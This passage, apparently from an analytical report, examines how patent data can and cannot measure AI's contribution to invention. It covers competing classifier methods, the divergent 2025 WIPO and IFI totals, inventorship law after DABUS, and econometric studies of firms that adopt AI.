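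Some findings hold whichever method is used. All four sets grew over the whole period and spread into more technical fields. IBM, Microsoft and Google are among the top five companies in each set, and none shows a steady trend toward a few firms owning a larger share. Hötte and colleagues recommend using several methods and relying on the results they share. However, their data stop three years before ChatGPT's release, so the study does not show how the methods would compare on today's patents.

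The choice of method can matter even more in worldwide comparisons. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, has used a search with codes and keywords to supply figures for Stanford's widely cited AI Index. Pairolero and colleagues report that the search found about 10,000 granted patents and 65,000 applications worldwide in 2020. The original AI Patent Dataset, with its threshold set to balance precision and recall, found nearly 150,000 documents in the United States alone.

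### Two totals for 2025

The latest worldwide figures differ by a factor of two. WIPO's *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026) counts more than 435,000 AI patent families published in 2025. IFI CLAIMS, a company that sells patent data, counts 209,518 AI applications for the same year in *Inventing AI* (2026). The family count is the larger of the two, although a count of families should normally be smaller than a count of applications.

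The figures for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, help explain the gap. The numbers below for IFI's two subgroups are calculated from the percentages it published.

| | WIPO | IFI CLAIMS |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Patent families published in 2025 | Applications, described as filed in 2025 |
| Generative AI | 37,808 | About 48,000 |
| All other AI | About 397,000 | About 161,000 |
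| Total | More than 435,000 | 209,518 |

For generative AI, IFI's figure is moderately higher, as expected for a count of applications. The whole gap therefore comes from the rest of AI, where WIPO's count is more than twice IFI's. The most likely explanation is that WIPO defines AI more broadly. Differences in the underlying records probably matter less, because WIPO's charts also draw on IFI's database.

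Timing may account for some of the gap. If IFI did count by filing date, its total is incomplete, because the 18-month wait for publication means many applications from late 2025 will not appear until 2027. WIPO counted by publication date, so its 2025 figure should change little, but it mostly describes inventions from 2023 and early 2024.

Generative AI's share of AI patents also depends on the definitions used. It is 8.7% of AI patent families according to WIPO and 23% of AI applications according to IFI. An analyst who quoted WIPO for one year and IFI for the next could make it look as if generative AI were taking over the field.

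### What has grown since ChatGPT

WIPO's own series is more useful for following change because it applies the same approach to each year. It shows about 14,000 generative AI patent families in 2023, 18,862 in 2024 and 37,808 in 2025, so the number grew by about a third in one year and doubled in the next. More than 56,000 families appeared in 2024 and 2025 together, more than in the previous ten years combined.

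WIPO attributes the jump to the research that followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The timing fits, since an application from the second half of 2023 would normally become public in the first half of 2025. But the figures include nearly 3,000 patent families from one Japanese company, SoftBank, and only about 9% of the 2025 families were international. The series is good evidence that companies rushed to file patents on generative AI, but weaker evidence of how much they invented.

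IPWatchdog's *Global AI Patent Grants Top 100,000 for First Time*, a news report on IFI's figures, puts the number of AI patents granted worldwide in 2025 at 107,279, which is 83% more than three years earlier. In the United States, however, AI grants were about 7% lower than in 2023, although grants for generative AI rose by 11% over the latest year.

Examination takes years, so the fall in US grants is weak evidence of what American laboratories were doing in 2025. But delay can't fully explain the fall, because IFI finds that US applications have leveled off too. By WIPO's count, the number of generative AI patent families with inventors in the United States nearly quadrupled, from 1,185 in 2023 to more than 4,380 in 2025. These figures are compatible if companies shifted from older kinds of AI to generative AI.

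IFI also tracks "agentic" AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks in several steps. Its share depends on which applications are in the total:

| Share of AI applications in IFI's 2025 figures | Worldwide | United States only |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | 23% | 16% |
| Agentic AI | 9% | 15% |

IPWatchdog's report presents the American shares of 15% and 16% as worldwide shares. The two pages also give different growth figures. IFI says agentic applications rose by 59% worldwide over two years, but IPWatchdog gives 59% for one year and 137% for two. Until IFI clarifies this, it is safer to say only that the category is growing quickly.

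### When inventors change their vocabulary

Categories can also grow or shrink because applicants start to describe the same technology differently. WIPO sorts generative AI patent families by type of model, using their titles, abstracts and claims. Two of its types are "autoregressive models", which produce a sequence one piece at a time, each based on the pieces before it, and "large language models". WIPO points out that large language models are themselves autoregressive, so the two categories overlap by definition.

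The counts have nevertheless diverged. Between 2023 and 2025, patent families in the autoregressive category rose from 126 to 557, while those in the large language model category rose from 881 to more than 14,100. WIPO thinks applicants are now using the more popular name. Someone who followed only the autoregressive category would conclude that this kind of model was a minor specialty, even though it had become the basis of most chatbots.

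The growth of the "large language model" category could be misleading in the other direction. Some of it is new research, but some may come from applicants using the term for work they would previously have called natural language processing. WIPO's counts don't show how much. Changing terminology is a particular problem for fixed keyword lists. Adding a new term makes the count rise as the term becomes popular, but leaving it out means the list gradually misses more of the field's patents.

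A change in technology can have a similar effect. The number of generative AI patent families dealing with speech, voice or music fell in 2024 before recovering to 3,538 in 2025, although companies were releasing voice assistants and music generators throughout. WIPO suggests that developers increasingly build these products on general language models, so their patents may be counted under text, which would explain part of the fall.

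Combining the categories avoids some of these errors, but only if the broader search still finds the patents. It also hides real shifts that a forecaster may want to follow, such as the move toward agents. A sensible check is to test whether the method finds both the old and new patents in a sample covering the same technology.

### Comparing the United States and China

Vocabulary is harder to handle across languages and legal systems, and the AI Patent Dataset covers only the United States. Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, developed a classifier for both countries by taking PatentSBERTa, a language model designed for patent texts, and training it further on hand-labeled documents from the AI Patent Dataset. The classifier had 97.0% precision and 91.3% recall. By the earlier equation, it would undercount AI patents by about 6%.

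These scores are not comparable with the much lower 39% precision in the second check of the USPTO's update, because that check covered only documents on which two classifiers had disagreed. Such documents are likely to be unusually difficult. A high score shows that a classifier reproduces the labels people gave it, but the patent examiners' experience suggests that people apply those labels inconsistently. Fang and colleagues tested their selection of Chinese patents less directly, by checking that the patents had the expected citations and vocabulary.

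A classifier that identifies AI patents was applied to patents granted in the United States from 1976 to 2023 and in China from 2010 to 2023. AI patenting grew rapidly in both countries, and China has overtaken the United States in recent annual counts. The two countries have also become more alike in the share of their patents that concerns AI and in the kinds of AI they patent.

AI patents in the United States are concentrated in large private companies and established technology centers, while those in China are spread more widely, with bigger roles for universities and state-owned enterprises. Citations between the two countries show that Chinese AI inventors rely more on advanced American work than American inventors do on Chinese work. The United States may therefore still produce more of the ideas that others build on, even though China leads in annual patents.

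Fang and colleagues also find that companies with AI patents have higher stock market valuations in both countries. This is some evidence that the patents they selected are meaningful, but it could also mean that successful companies are more likely to work on AI.

### Research on AI is different from research by AI

Even a classifier that made no mistakes and used a definition of AI that everyone accepted would count only the inventions about AI that people had chosen to patent. That count would be a reasonable but late sign of how much effort companies were putting into the field. Their effort could contribute to a takeoff by producing better AI systems, but the count would not show whether those systems had begun to do any of the inventing.

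*Inventing AI*, the USPTO's 2020 study, blurs the distinction between inventions that contain AI and inventions made with its help. It reports that 25% of the American inventors who received patents in 2018 had at least one AI patent, up from 1% in 1976. The USPTO describes these inventors as having used AI in their inventions, which is true in the sense that the inventions contained AI. But the University of Minnesota's visibility camera would count toward such a figure even if its inventors had designed it without using AI.

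If AI systems took over half the work of designing new neural networks, companies might respond by employing fewer engineers instead of filing more patents. In that case, the number of AI patents would stay the same, even though this is the kind of change a forecaster wants to detect.

In other fields, inventions made with AI may not be counted, as the halicin example showed. WIPO's generative AI figures for 2025 include 766 patent families dealing with molecules, genes and proteins. A patent on a model that designs proteins would be counted there, but a patent on a protein the model designed probably would not, unless the applicant chose to describe the model.

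## Finding inventions made with the help of AI

Patent classifications have no code for AI-assisted inventions, so researchers have looked instead for citations to papers on AI and descriptions of the software that the inventors used. Few patents contain these traces, partly because of inventorship law.

### AI papers in the reference list

The economist Antonin Bergeaud, in *L’intelligence artificielle au service de l’innovation* (2025), used citations to estimate how many American patents draw on AI. His method has four steps:

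1. He took the 7.1 million patents that the USPTO granted between 1990 and 2024, with their filing dates and classification codes.
2. He collected their non-patent citations, which are references to scientific papers and other documents that are not patents. Applicants write these in no fixed format, so he relied on a public database that matches them to OpenAlex, a catalog of academic publications.
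3. He looked up each paper in a dataset from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose classifier reads English abstracts and decides whether a paper is about AI. Of 98 million papers with usable abstracts, 3.5 million, or 3.6%, count as AI.
4. He labeled a patent as "using AI" if it cites at least one of those papers.

The average American patent cites 4.5 papers that appear in OpenAlex, while the average European patent cites 0.9, largely because examiners work differently. Bergeaud therefore left out European patents. This biases the results toward American companies, though many foreign companies also patent in the United States.

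The rule selects 97,259 patents. He reports this as 1.2% of the total, although 97,259 out of 7.1 million is 1.4%. Among patents with at least one non-patent citation, the share is 4%. He considers the count a lower bound, since many patents cite no papers and many papers have no abstract to classify.

The share by filing date was close to zero before 2010 and then rose quickly to about 5%. The paper's abstract gives December 2024 as the date for the 5%, but the main text gives 2022. The 2022 date is more plausible, because the citation data are from June 2024 and the chart stops before then. The end of the series is also unreliable. The rise stops in 2022, which Bergeaud attributes to incomplete data, and the sample contains only granted patents, so its newest filings are the ones that examiners approved fastest. The series mostly covers research done before ChatGPT was released.

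Three quarters of the selected patents have a code from G06, the class for computing. Only about 13,000, less than 0.2% of all the patents in the study, have no code from the wider physics section that contains G06. The share of selected patents has grown in every field except textiles, and it has reached a significant level in electronics and in industrial processes and transport. It has grown slowly in chemistry, which is surprising because drug discovery is so often used as the example of AI-assisted invention. Chemists may have made little use of AI in those years, or they may have used it without citing AI papers. The method can't distinguish between these explanations.

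### Better patents, but not necessarily because of AI

Bergeaud also asked whether the patents that cite AI papers are of higher quality than others. For each patent $p$, he estimated

$$m_p = \beta \, AI_p + \gamma_{t(p),k(p)} + \varepsilon_p$$

Here $m_p$ is a measure of patent quality, and $AI_p$ is 1 if the patent cites an AI paper and 0 otherwise. The term $\gamma$ accounts for what is typical of patents filed in the same month $t$ and the same technical class $k$, and $\varepsilon$ is everything else. So $\beta$ is the difference in quality between AI-citing patents and other patents of the same age and field.

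AI-citing patents receive nearly 1.9 times as many forward citations in their first five years ($\beta$ is 0.63 in a multiplicative model, which gives a ratio of $e^{0.63}$). They are also about 11 percentage points more likely to be among the 10% of patents whose text differs most from earlier patents, which roughly doubles the usual chance.

The comparison favors the AI group, though. Every patent in that group cites at least one paper by definition, while about half of the full sample cites none, and patents that cite papers tend to be more influential anyway. Such patents receive 22 citations on average in Bergeaud's data, which implies about 8 for the rest. When he drops the patents that cite no papers, the coefficient falls from 0.63 to 0.41 and the AI group's citation advantage shrinks from 87% to 51%, although he writes that dropping them has no impact on his results.

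The remaining advantage could partly reflect the length of reference lists. If applicants chose papers at random, a patent citing one paper would have a 3.6% chance of counting as "using AI", and one citing 20 would have a 52% chance. Applicants don't choose at random, but a longer list is still more likely to include an AI paper, and companies may prepare longer lists for the inventions they care about most. Crowded fields also produce more citations. Within a broad technical class, machine learning is likely to be one of the faster-growing areas, so an early patent there has more later patents that could cite it.

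Even a better-matched comparison would not show that AI had improved the research. A company may try AI first on its most ambitious projects, or it may be able to afford both AI specialists and good chemists. Bergeaud accepts that his figures fit either explanation, and says the method can't identify a causal effect on research productivity.

### What the citations miss

The label "using AI" is harder to defend than the count. Bergeaud wants to measure AI as an input to invention rather than inventions about AI, but Hötte and colleagues used almost the same rule to count patents *about* AI. Two hypothetical patents could cite the same paper on image recognition, one for a milking robot that uses a camera to find the udder, and the other for a new pigment whose inventors used image-recognition software to sort thousands of microscope pictures. AI is part of the robot, but it is not part of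 the pigment, only of the research that produced it. The rule counts both patents, and one like the robot's could easily be among the 13,000 outside physics and computing.

Three quarters of the patents are in computing, so probably many more of them cover products that use AI, such as robots, than products AI helped invent, such as pigments. Reading a random sample of about 400 of the 13,000 patents would be enough to estimate the share that used AI in research to within five percentage points, provided the texts made clear whether it was used.

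The result also depends heavily on which papers count as AI. Hötte and colleagues found nearly twice as many patents as Bergeaud, over a shorter period. Both studied granted US patents and required only one citation to an AI paper, so the most likely explanation is that they defined AI papers differently.

The method also misses inventors who use AI and cite nothing. A chemist who asks a chatbot to suggest a solvent has no reason to cite a paper. Patents rarely mention even AlphaFold 2, a famous research tool that Google DeepMind released in 2021. It predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and anyone can download about 200 million of its predictions for free. According to Fortune (2025), more than 3.3 million people have used AlphaFold 2 and more than 40,000 academic papers cite it directly, but just over 400 successful patent applications mention it, or about one for every hundred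 papers.

Some of the gap is due to delay, since patents on work begun in 2022 may still be under examination. Many users are also academics or students who never file patents. But a company can also download a predicted structure, design a drug to fit it and patent the drug without mentioning where the structure came from.

Tracking references to a single research tool has an advantage over tracking references to AI papers in general. Companies don't build AlphaFold into their products, so a reference to it usually means that someone used it in research, or at least considered doing so. Innovation Growth Lab (2025) took this approach on a large scale, using 5 million academic publications, clinical articles, patents and protein structures to measure how AlphaFold 2 is associated with scientific productivity and practical applications. However, the results cover only one tool in one area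 of biology. To extend the approach, an analyst would need a list of such tools for every field, and it would have to exclude general chatbots because companies also build them into products.

### Searching for AI in the description

A text search could look for patents that mention using AI in design, screening or simulation. The search would have to distinguish "the device contains a neural network" from "we used a neural network to choose the compound". The position of the AI terms would help, because terms in the claims usually mean that AI is part of what the applicant wants to protect. Terms that appear only in the account of the experiments are more likely to describe how the inventors worked.

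Existing patent searches mostly don't separate inventions that contain AI from inventions made with its help. A search published by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, found 7,745 patent families that apply AI in medicines and pharmaceuticals, with filings rising over the past decade. Many of them concern genome analysis, medical imaging or better diagnosis. A program that reads scans is an AI product, even if it also helps researchers, so the total is not the number of drugs discovered with AI.

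The USPTO's AI Patent Dataset comes a little closer to identifying inventions made with AI. For the 2023 update, Pairolero and colleagues added training examples from patents published since 2018 that describe new ways of using AI to "augment invention". But the classifier labels patents by kind of AI, such as machine learning or computer vision, so a patent whose inventors used a neural network in the laboratory would get the same label as a patent on the network itself.

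Published accuracy figures for text searches generally concern this older task of finding patents about AI, and they don't apply to searches for AI-assisted inventions. People could fairly easily measure the precision of such a search by reading a sample of the results. Recall is harder to measure because readers can label only what the applicant wrote. If a model designed a drug but the patent never mentions the model, readers would mark the patent as unrelated to AI, and a search that skipped it would appear to be right. That search could have perfect recall on the labeled sample and still miss most AI-assisted inventions.

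### Why the inventor is always a person

The front page of a patent lists its inventors, and in 2019 Stephen Thaler filed two US applications that named his AI system DABUS as the only one. One was for a fractal food container and the other for a flashing light for search-and-rescue emergencies. According to R&D World's *When AI does the inventing, the patent system doesn’t want to know*, he argued that naming himself would be a false statement to the government. The US patent office replied that conceiving an invention is a "mental act" and that a machine has no mind.

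*Inventorship in AI-Assisted Inventions* (Shchetynin, Usta and Khan, 2026) compares the results in different countries. The table combines that paper's account with other published rulings.

| Where | What happened to DABUS | What applicants can do |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A federal appeals court ruled in 2022 that inventors must be human, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case | Name the people who conceived the invention |
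| European Patent Office | The office refused both applications and its appeal board agreed in 2021 | Name a person; the office does not check whether the choice is accurate |
| United Kingdom | The patent office refused the applications and the courts upheld the refusal | Name the human "deviser" of the inventive concept |
| Germany | The courts rejected DABUS as inventor but accepted Thaler, with a note about DABUS | Name a person, and mention the AI if they wish |
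| China | The patent office refused because an inventor must be a natural person | Name a person who made a creative contribution |
| South Africa | The office granted a patent after checking only the formalities | No court has tested the patent |

The German note comes closest to a public record of a machine's role. It describes Thaler as the person "who prompted the artificial intelligence DABUS to create the invention". Thaler told R&D World that nobody had asked him about the wording and that DABUS "is not a prompting system". Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered the extra words legally irrelevant. Applicants may add such wording but don't have to, so counting it is unlikely to produce a useful statistic.

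None of this prevents people from patenting inventions they made with AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Patent Law* notes that the American judges expressly left open whether such inventions can be patented. The USPTO has since answered that question twice.

In February 2024 the office adapted a test that courts use to decide who counts as a joint inventor. Each claim needed a significant contribution from at least one person. It was not enough to give an AI system a general problem, recognize that its answer was useful, or own the system. Writing a prompt to draw out a particular solution could be enough. The office admitted that there was "no bright-line test".

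The US Patent and Trademark Office withdrew its earlier guidance on AI-assisted inventions in November 2025. The joint-inventor test still applies when several people work together, but Bloomberg Government's *How Do You Characterize AI's Contributions in Drug Discovery?* explains that it no longer applies to one person working with AI, because the AI can't be a joint inventor. The new guidance treats AI as a tool comparable to laboratory equipment, according to *Intellectual Property Challenges in AI-Driven Drug Discovery*, an article from the American law firm Sterne Kessler. Under the ordinary standard, which applies here, a person must have formed a "definite and permanent idea" of the complete invention.

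That standard is easy to apply when an engineer sketches a hinge and uses software to test it. If a model proposes a molecule that no chemist had thought of, it is much less clear when a person formed the idea. The chemist might have formed it when reading the model's output, or only after changing the molecule and finding that it worked. The new guidance treats AI like a microscope, even though AI, unlike a microscope, can suggest what to patent.

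The European Patent Office also groups together cases that a forecaster would want to separate. According to Shchetynin and colleagues, it distinguishes between a person using AI to check a result, a person setting a problem that AI then solves, and AI finding and solving a problem without human direction. The office regards AI as a tool in the first two situations, and in 2023 it described the third as science fiction. But in the second, the central idea may well come from the AI, and the front page of the patent looks the same as it would if AI had only checked a result.

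Britain considered changing its law but decided against it after a consultation in 2021. Its patent office received 48 responses and concluded that the existing rules gave enough protection to AI-assisted inventions.

### Why applicants say little about AI

Shchetynin and colleagues point out that in most countries, patent applicants must explain how to reproduce an invention but not how they arrived at it. For a drug, they must explain how to make the compound and what it does. Another chemist can follow these instructions without knowing whether the idea came from a computer, a textbook or an accident.

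Mentioning AI can also be risky. In the United States, a court may invalidate a patent that names the wrong inventors. Normally the person most likely to object is a colleague the company left out. An AI system can't file a complaint, but a competitor could challenge the patent using a paragraph that describes how software designed the molecule. The competitor could also use that paragraph to argue that the invention was obvious, because any chemist with the same software would have found it. The applicant might also prefer not to tell rivals how its software works.

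Companies do like to tell investors about their AI, but they can do that in a press release.

Requiring patent applicants to disclose their use of AI could make these inventions easier to find. WIPO's policy toolkit, *Getting the innovation ecosystem ready for AI* (2024), outlines what applicants might have to report, including which AI tools and training data they used, or what the AI and the humans each contributed. Even a checkbox on the application would let analysts count the inventions declared as AI-assisted, although a company that feared losing its patent would have a reason to leave the box empty.

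Sterne Kessler's *AI Is Inventing Molecules* proposes instead that Congress let the owners of inventions file applications without naming any inventors. This would remove much of the legal risk of admitting that AI did the work. But it would not require anyone to disclose AI's role, and researchers would lose the names they now use to study who invents and how large their teams are.

### A check against known cases

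Patent texts alone can't show how many AI-assisted inventions a search misses. But an analyst could list inventions known from other sources to have come from AI, find their patents and check whether a reader could tell from the text that AI was involved.

Rentosertib is a good first case. It is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and it works by blocking an enzyme called TNIK. Its developer, Insilico Medicine (2026), announced the start of a Phase III trial in July and said that its AI platform had "discovered and designed" the drug. On another page, the company says that a program called PandaOmics identified TNIK as a target for treating fibrosis and that a second program, Chemistry42, generated candidate molecules to block it.

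Two US patents protect the drug, according to *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe. Patent 11,795,160 claims a group of compounds that includes rentosertib, and patent 11,739,078 claims methods of inhibiting an enzyme with a similar group of compounds. Both name only people as inventors. Steptoe suggests that a challenger could use Insilico's account to argue that AI, not the named inventors, conceived the molecule. Insilico could reply that it named all the humans who contributed, as the DABUS ruling requires. It also has a process for documenting what each inventor did, which would help in court but doesn't help someone analyzing the public record.

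Insilico's filings on the same enzyme look like ordinary chemistry. The front page of *Methods of Inhibiting Kinases* (Aliper, Aladinskiy and Zavoronkovs, 2020) lists three inventors in Moscow and Hong Kong, and every classification code is for a type of ring-shaped organic compound. The background section describes TNIK's known biology and calls it an attractive target for treating colorectal cancer. It doesn't mention AI or explain how the company chose the enzyme. The abstract of a later application on TNIK inhibitors, *Analogs for the Treatment of Disease* (European Patent Office, 2024), is about chemical formulas and treatments. A search of titles, abstracts and codes would not connect either application with AI.

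The rest of Insilico's portfolio follows the same pattern. The database page *Insilico Medicine IP Limited*, from IPqwery, lists 127 patent records for the company. The 14 newest were filed from October 2024 to April 2025. Twelve are for drugs. They have codes for chemistry and medicine, and their abstracts don't mention AI. The other two are for software that designs or analyzes molecules, and they have codes for computational biology and chemistry. Someone searching for AI patents would probably find the software and miss the drugs. Insilico may have relied on AI more for some of the twelve drug patents than for others, but few companies advertise their use of AI more.

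One company is not enough to estimate a miss rate. R&D World describes several other cases that could go on the list:

- The patent filings on halicin, the antibiotic that a neural network helped to find, list human scientists.
- Microsoft used AI to screen 32 million candidates and found a promising battery material.
- At Stanford, a team of AI agents designed 92 nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, and two of them bound better to recent variants of the COVID-19 virus.
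- OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory, where it designed and ran more than 36,000 protein-making experiments and cut the cost by 40% compared with the previous benchmark.

Nobody filed a patent on the GPT-5 result, so no method of reading patents would find it. Even if someone had, the inventor would have been hard to identify. GPT-5 suggested an important change of ingredient before it had access to the preprint behind the benchmark, but the Stanford bioengineer whose laboratory set that benchmark called the final recipe "broadly similar" to his own.

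A useful check would record one of three outcomes for each invention: no patent, a patent that doesn't mention AI's role, or a patent that does. The analyst should choose the list of inventions before opening any patents, to avoid favoring cases that are easy to find. The analyst should also search each patent's whole description, because a mention could be hidden among hundreds of pages of chemical examples. The share of patented inventions whose patents mention AI's role would be the highest recall any text search could achieve on that list.

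Publicly known cases are atypical, however, because they come from companies and universities that wanted people to know about their AI. An ordinary manufacturer may be more or less open in its patents. Shchetynin and colleagues propose an experiment that could supply better-controlled examples. Volunteers would create inventions with different, documented amounts of human and AI work and file for patents in several countries. The aim is to get patent offices and courts to rule on how much a person must contribute. The applications could also be used to test search methods, if the volunteers wrote them the way companies normally do.

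An estimate of recall would let an analyst correct the totals. If a search selected 1,000 patents with 80% precision, and recall was estimated at 10%, the real number of AI-assisted patents would be about 8,000. But recall can change over time. If companies decided that the 2025 guidance had made it safer to mention AI, and twice as many did so, the search would find twice as many patents even with no change in how anyone invents. Analysts would have to repeat the check for each year's filings, with a fresh list of known cases, before they could read the trend as a change in research.

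## Studies of how AI use affects patenting

Patents seldom reveal whether their inventors used AI, so some economists use other records to find out which firms or researchers have adopted it. They then check whether these adopters go on to patent more than others do. Because the comparison can cover everything a firm patents, the economists don't have to identify which inventions were AI-assisted.

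### How the comparison works

Suppose a pump manufacturer installs machine-learning software in 2017, and its patent applications rise from 50 a year to 65, an increase of 30%. Applications from a similar company without the software rise from 40 to 48, an increase of 20%. The second company's growth is an estimate of how much the first company's applications would have grown without AI. Dividing 1.30 by 1.20 gives 1.083, so the software is estimated to have increased applications by about 8%.

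Economists call this design difference-in-differences. It removes the effect of anything that stays constant at a firm, such as a long habit of patenting heavily, and of anything that affects all firms alike, such as a change in fees. The remaining difference is an effect of AI only under certain conditions:

- Without AI, the adopters' patents would have grown at the same rate as the other firms' patents.
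- Nothing else that matters for patenting changed at the adopters around the same time. A new research director might buy AI software and hire 50 engineers in the same year.
- The other firms' patenting did not change because of the adopters. If adopters hire away their inventors, the gap widens from both sides.
- The recorded adoption date is close to the date when researchers began to use AI.

Even when all of this holds, the result is about patents. AI could have raised the propensity to patent without producing any more inventions.

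### Patenting after a firm installs AI

Acharya, Shao and Xu, in *AI and Productivity*, applied this design to 2,600 publicly listed American firms. They counted 791,040 patents that these firms applied for between 2011 and 2021 and later received. They identified AI users from a commercial database of the IT products at each firm's sites. The database's owner compiles it from interviews with IT executives, job postings and vendors' customer lists. They dated a firm's adoption to the year an AI product first appeared at any of its sites. The AI products included TensorFlow, a free toolkit for building neural networks, and Microsoft's machine-learning service. One firm in five adopted AI, the earliest in 2016.

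They compared each year's adopters with firms that had not adopted AI by then, including those that never did. (Earlier adopters would be a poor comparison, because their patenting might still be growing as a result of AI.) In slightly simplified form, their model is

$$E[P_{i,t+h}] = \exp(\beta_h \, AI_{i,t} + \alpha_i + \psi_{t+h})$$

Here $P_{i,t+h}$ is the number of patents firm $i$ files $h$ years after year $t$, and $AI_{i,t}$ is 1 if the firm uses AI in year $t$ and 0 otherwise. $\alpha_i$ accounts for the firm's usual level of patenting, and $\psi$ for the year's typical level. The percentage effect of using AI is $e^{\beta}-1$.

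For patents three years after adoption, $\beta$ is 0.175, so adopters filed about 19% more patents than they would have if they had followed the other firms' trend. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 28%. The two groups' trends did not differ significantly before adoption, and the gap became significant after two years. The gap remained when Acharya and colleagues excluded patents about AI, so it doesn't just reflect firms that bought AI software and began to patent AI products.

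But the adoption measure shows only that a firm had the software, not that its researchers used it. Adoption rates were highest in industries such as transportation, entertainment, retail and utilities, where a firm might well use machine learning to plan routes or predict sales. If researchers at many adopting firms didn't use the software, the effect at the other adopters would have to be very large to produce a 19% average. A simpler explanation for part of the rise is that firms bought AI while they were increasing their research anyway. Adopters did increase their R&D spending after adoption, although their total workforce and physical capital did not grow faster than other firms'.

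### Why almost every measure of quality rose

Acharya and colleagues also report that adopters' patents improved. Two of their measures, originality and generality, are based on how widely citations spread across technical fields. For originality, they take the share of a patent's own citations that goes to each field, square the shares, add them up and subtract the total from 1. A patent that cites only battery patents scores 0, and one that cites battery and textile patents equally scores 0.5. Generality applies the same calculation to the citations a patent receives from later patents.

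| Average for a firm's patents | Rise after three years, relative to non-adopters |
|---|---|
| Forward citations, adjusted for field and year | 39% |
| Generality | 57% |
| Originality | 22% |
| Technical distance from the firm's earlier patents | 13% |
| Number of claims | 17% |
| Share building mostly on knowledge the firm already used | 17% |
| Share building mostly on knowledge new to the firm | 21% |
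| Inventors per patent | 17% |
| How specialized the inventors are | 16% |
| How many core skills each team covers | 15% |

Surprisingly, patents that rely on the firm's existing knowledge and patents that depart from it both became more common. Eight of the ten measures also rose by similar amounts, between 13% and 22%, even though they capture quite different things.

The way the study treats missing values could explain much of this. A firm that files no patents in a year has no average number of claims for that year, and Acharya and colleagues set the missing value to zero. Suppose a firm files patents in three years out of four, each with 16 claims. Its average over the four years is 12. If it starts to file every year, the average rises by a third to 16, although each patent still has 16 claims. The same would happen to originality, team size and all the other measures in the table.

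Pending applications could add to the problem. The median firm that never adopted AI has one patent a year, while the median adopter has nine. If a firm's only application from 2021 was still pending when the researchers collected the data in 2025, all its averages for that year would be zero. A firm with nine applications could have one pending with little effect on its averages. Rerunning the analysis on only the years in which firms filed patents would show how much of the improvement is real.

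The increase in the number of patents is more trustworthy, because zero is the correct count for a firm with no patents. The increases in citations and generality are larger than the others, so they may partly reflect a real improvement, but the published results don't show how much.

### More inventors or more productive ones

Acharya and colleagues propose three ways in which AI could raise patenting: it makes research more efficient, changes whom firms employ as inventors, and helps teams combine knowledge from different fields. Their example is a battery material that Microsoft found with AI. Models and physics simulations cut the list of candidates to about 150, and researchers then chose 18 to test in the laboratory. The process took less than nine months, and Microsoft applied for a patent on the result. But this is a recent project at a company with its own AI research platform, whereas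 the firms in the sample had mostly bought standard software several years earlier.

Their evidence on efficiency is mixed. By their own measure, patents per inventor rose by about 18% in three years. But this measure is also set to zero in years without patents. The total number of inventors named on adopters' patents rose by 13.5%, and dividing the 19% rise in patents by this leaves only about 5% more patents per inventor. So most of the extra patents could have come from extra inventors. (The study counts people as inventors only in the years they file, so someone who had worked at the firm for a decade would look like an addition in the year of their first patent.)

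Patents per dollar of R&D spending also rose by about 18%. This ratio is closer to a measure of research productivity, and a firm that spends money on research but patents nothing is correctly counted as zero. But the figure is an average across firms, so a small firm that goes from one patent to two can affect it as much as a large firm that adds hundreds. The rise could also reflect more patents per invention rather than more inventions per dollar.

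If AI changed how these firms invented, one might expect them to recruit inventors who knew AI. The average share of inventors who had previously worked on AI patents was about 7% higher in the first two years, but this difference was only weakly significant, and by the third year it was no longer significant.

### Were the adopters going to patent more anyway?

Bergeaud's comparison of patents that cite AI papers with patents that don't could not separate the effect of AI from the kind of firm that uses it. Acharya and colleagues can separate the two better because they follow the same firms over time, but their adopters were very different from the other firms. Adopters averaged 66 patents a year, compared with 9 for the others, and the typical adopter had about ten times the assets. Acharya and colleagues find it reassuring that adopters spent less on R&D relative to their size, but given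 the difference in assets, adopters probably spent several times as much in dollars.

They ran several checks for selection:

- They gave more weight to non-adopters that resembled the adopters in assets, cash and market valuation. The results were similar, but they did not match the firms on earlier patenting or R&D.
- They assigned made-up adoption dates to firms that never adopted AI. No false increase appeared, though some of the estimates were significantly negative, which should seldom happen with random dates.
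- They used firms' ties to universities with strong AI research, measured by whom the firms had hired by 2010, to predict which firms would adopt AI. The idea is that these ties made adoption easier but had no other effect on later patenting.

The last check is meant to isolate the part of AI adoption that was unrelated to a firm's plans. The estimated effect on patents stays positive, but taken literally, the coefficient of 6.118 means that adopting AI multiplies a firm's patents by about 454 ($e^{6.118}$), turning 10 a year into more than 4,500. Because the ties to universities are fixed in 2010, this version of the model compares different firms in the same industry rather than changes within a firm. Firms that recruit from strong computer science departments probably also patent more for other reasons, even after accounting for ties to the ten top-ranked universities.

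The similar trends before adoption are therefore the best evidence that adopters' patenting was not already growing faster than other firms'. But they can't rule out a change of strategy that led a firm to buy AI and expand its research in the same year. The study is good evidence that listed firms patented more after adopting AI, but weaker evidence that AI caused the increase.

### The Toner-Rodgers paper

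A laboratory could avoid the selection problem by giving an AI tool to randomly chosen researchers. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a paper that appeared to describe such an experiment, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. He wrote that a large American company had given 1,018 scientists an AI tool for designing materials, in randomly ordered waves. Scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents.

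Economists and journalists cited the paper widely. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. MIT did not publish the details of its review, citing student privacy. Officials have cited the paper since then, so the 39% figure may still appear in policy documents without any warning.

The failed figure is not evidence either way about whether AI raises patenting, so forecasters should leave out both it and any estimate that relies on it.

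### What AI patents do for the firms that own them

Lee Branstetter of Carnegie Mellon University and his co-authors study a different question: whether firms do better after they patent an AI invention. Such an invention may have been made without AI's help. Forecasters sometimes cite both kinds of study as evidence on "AI and innovation".

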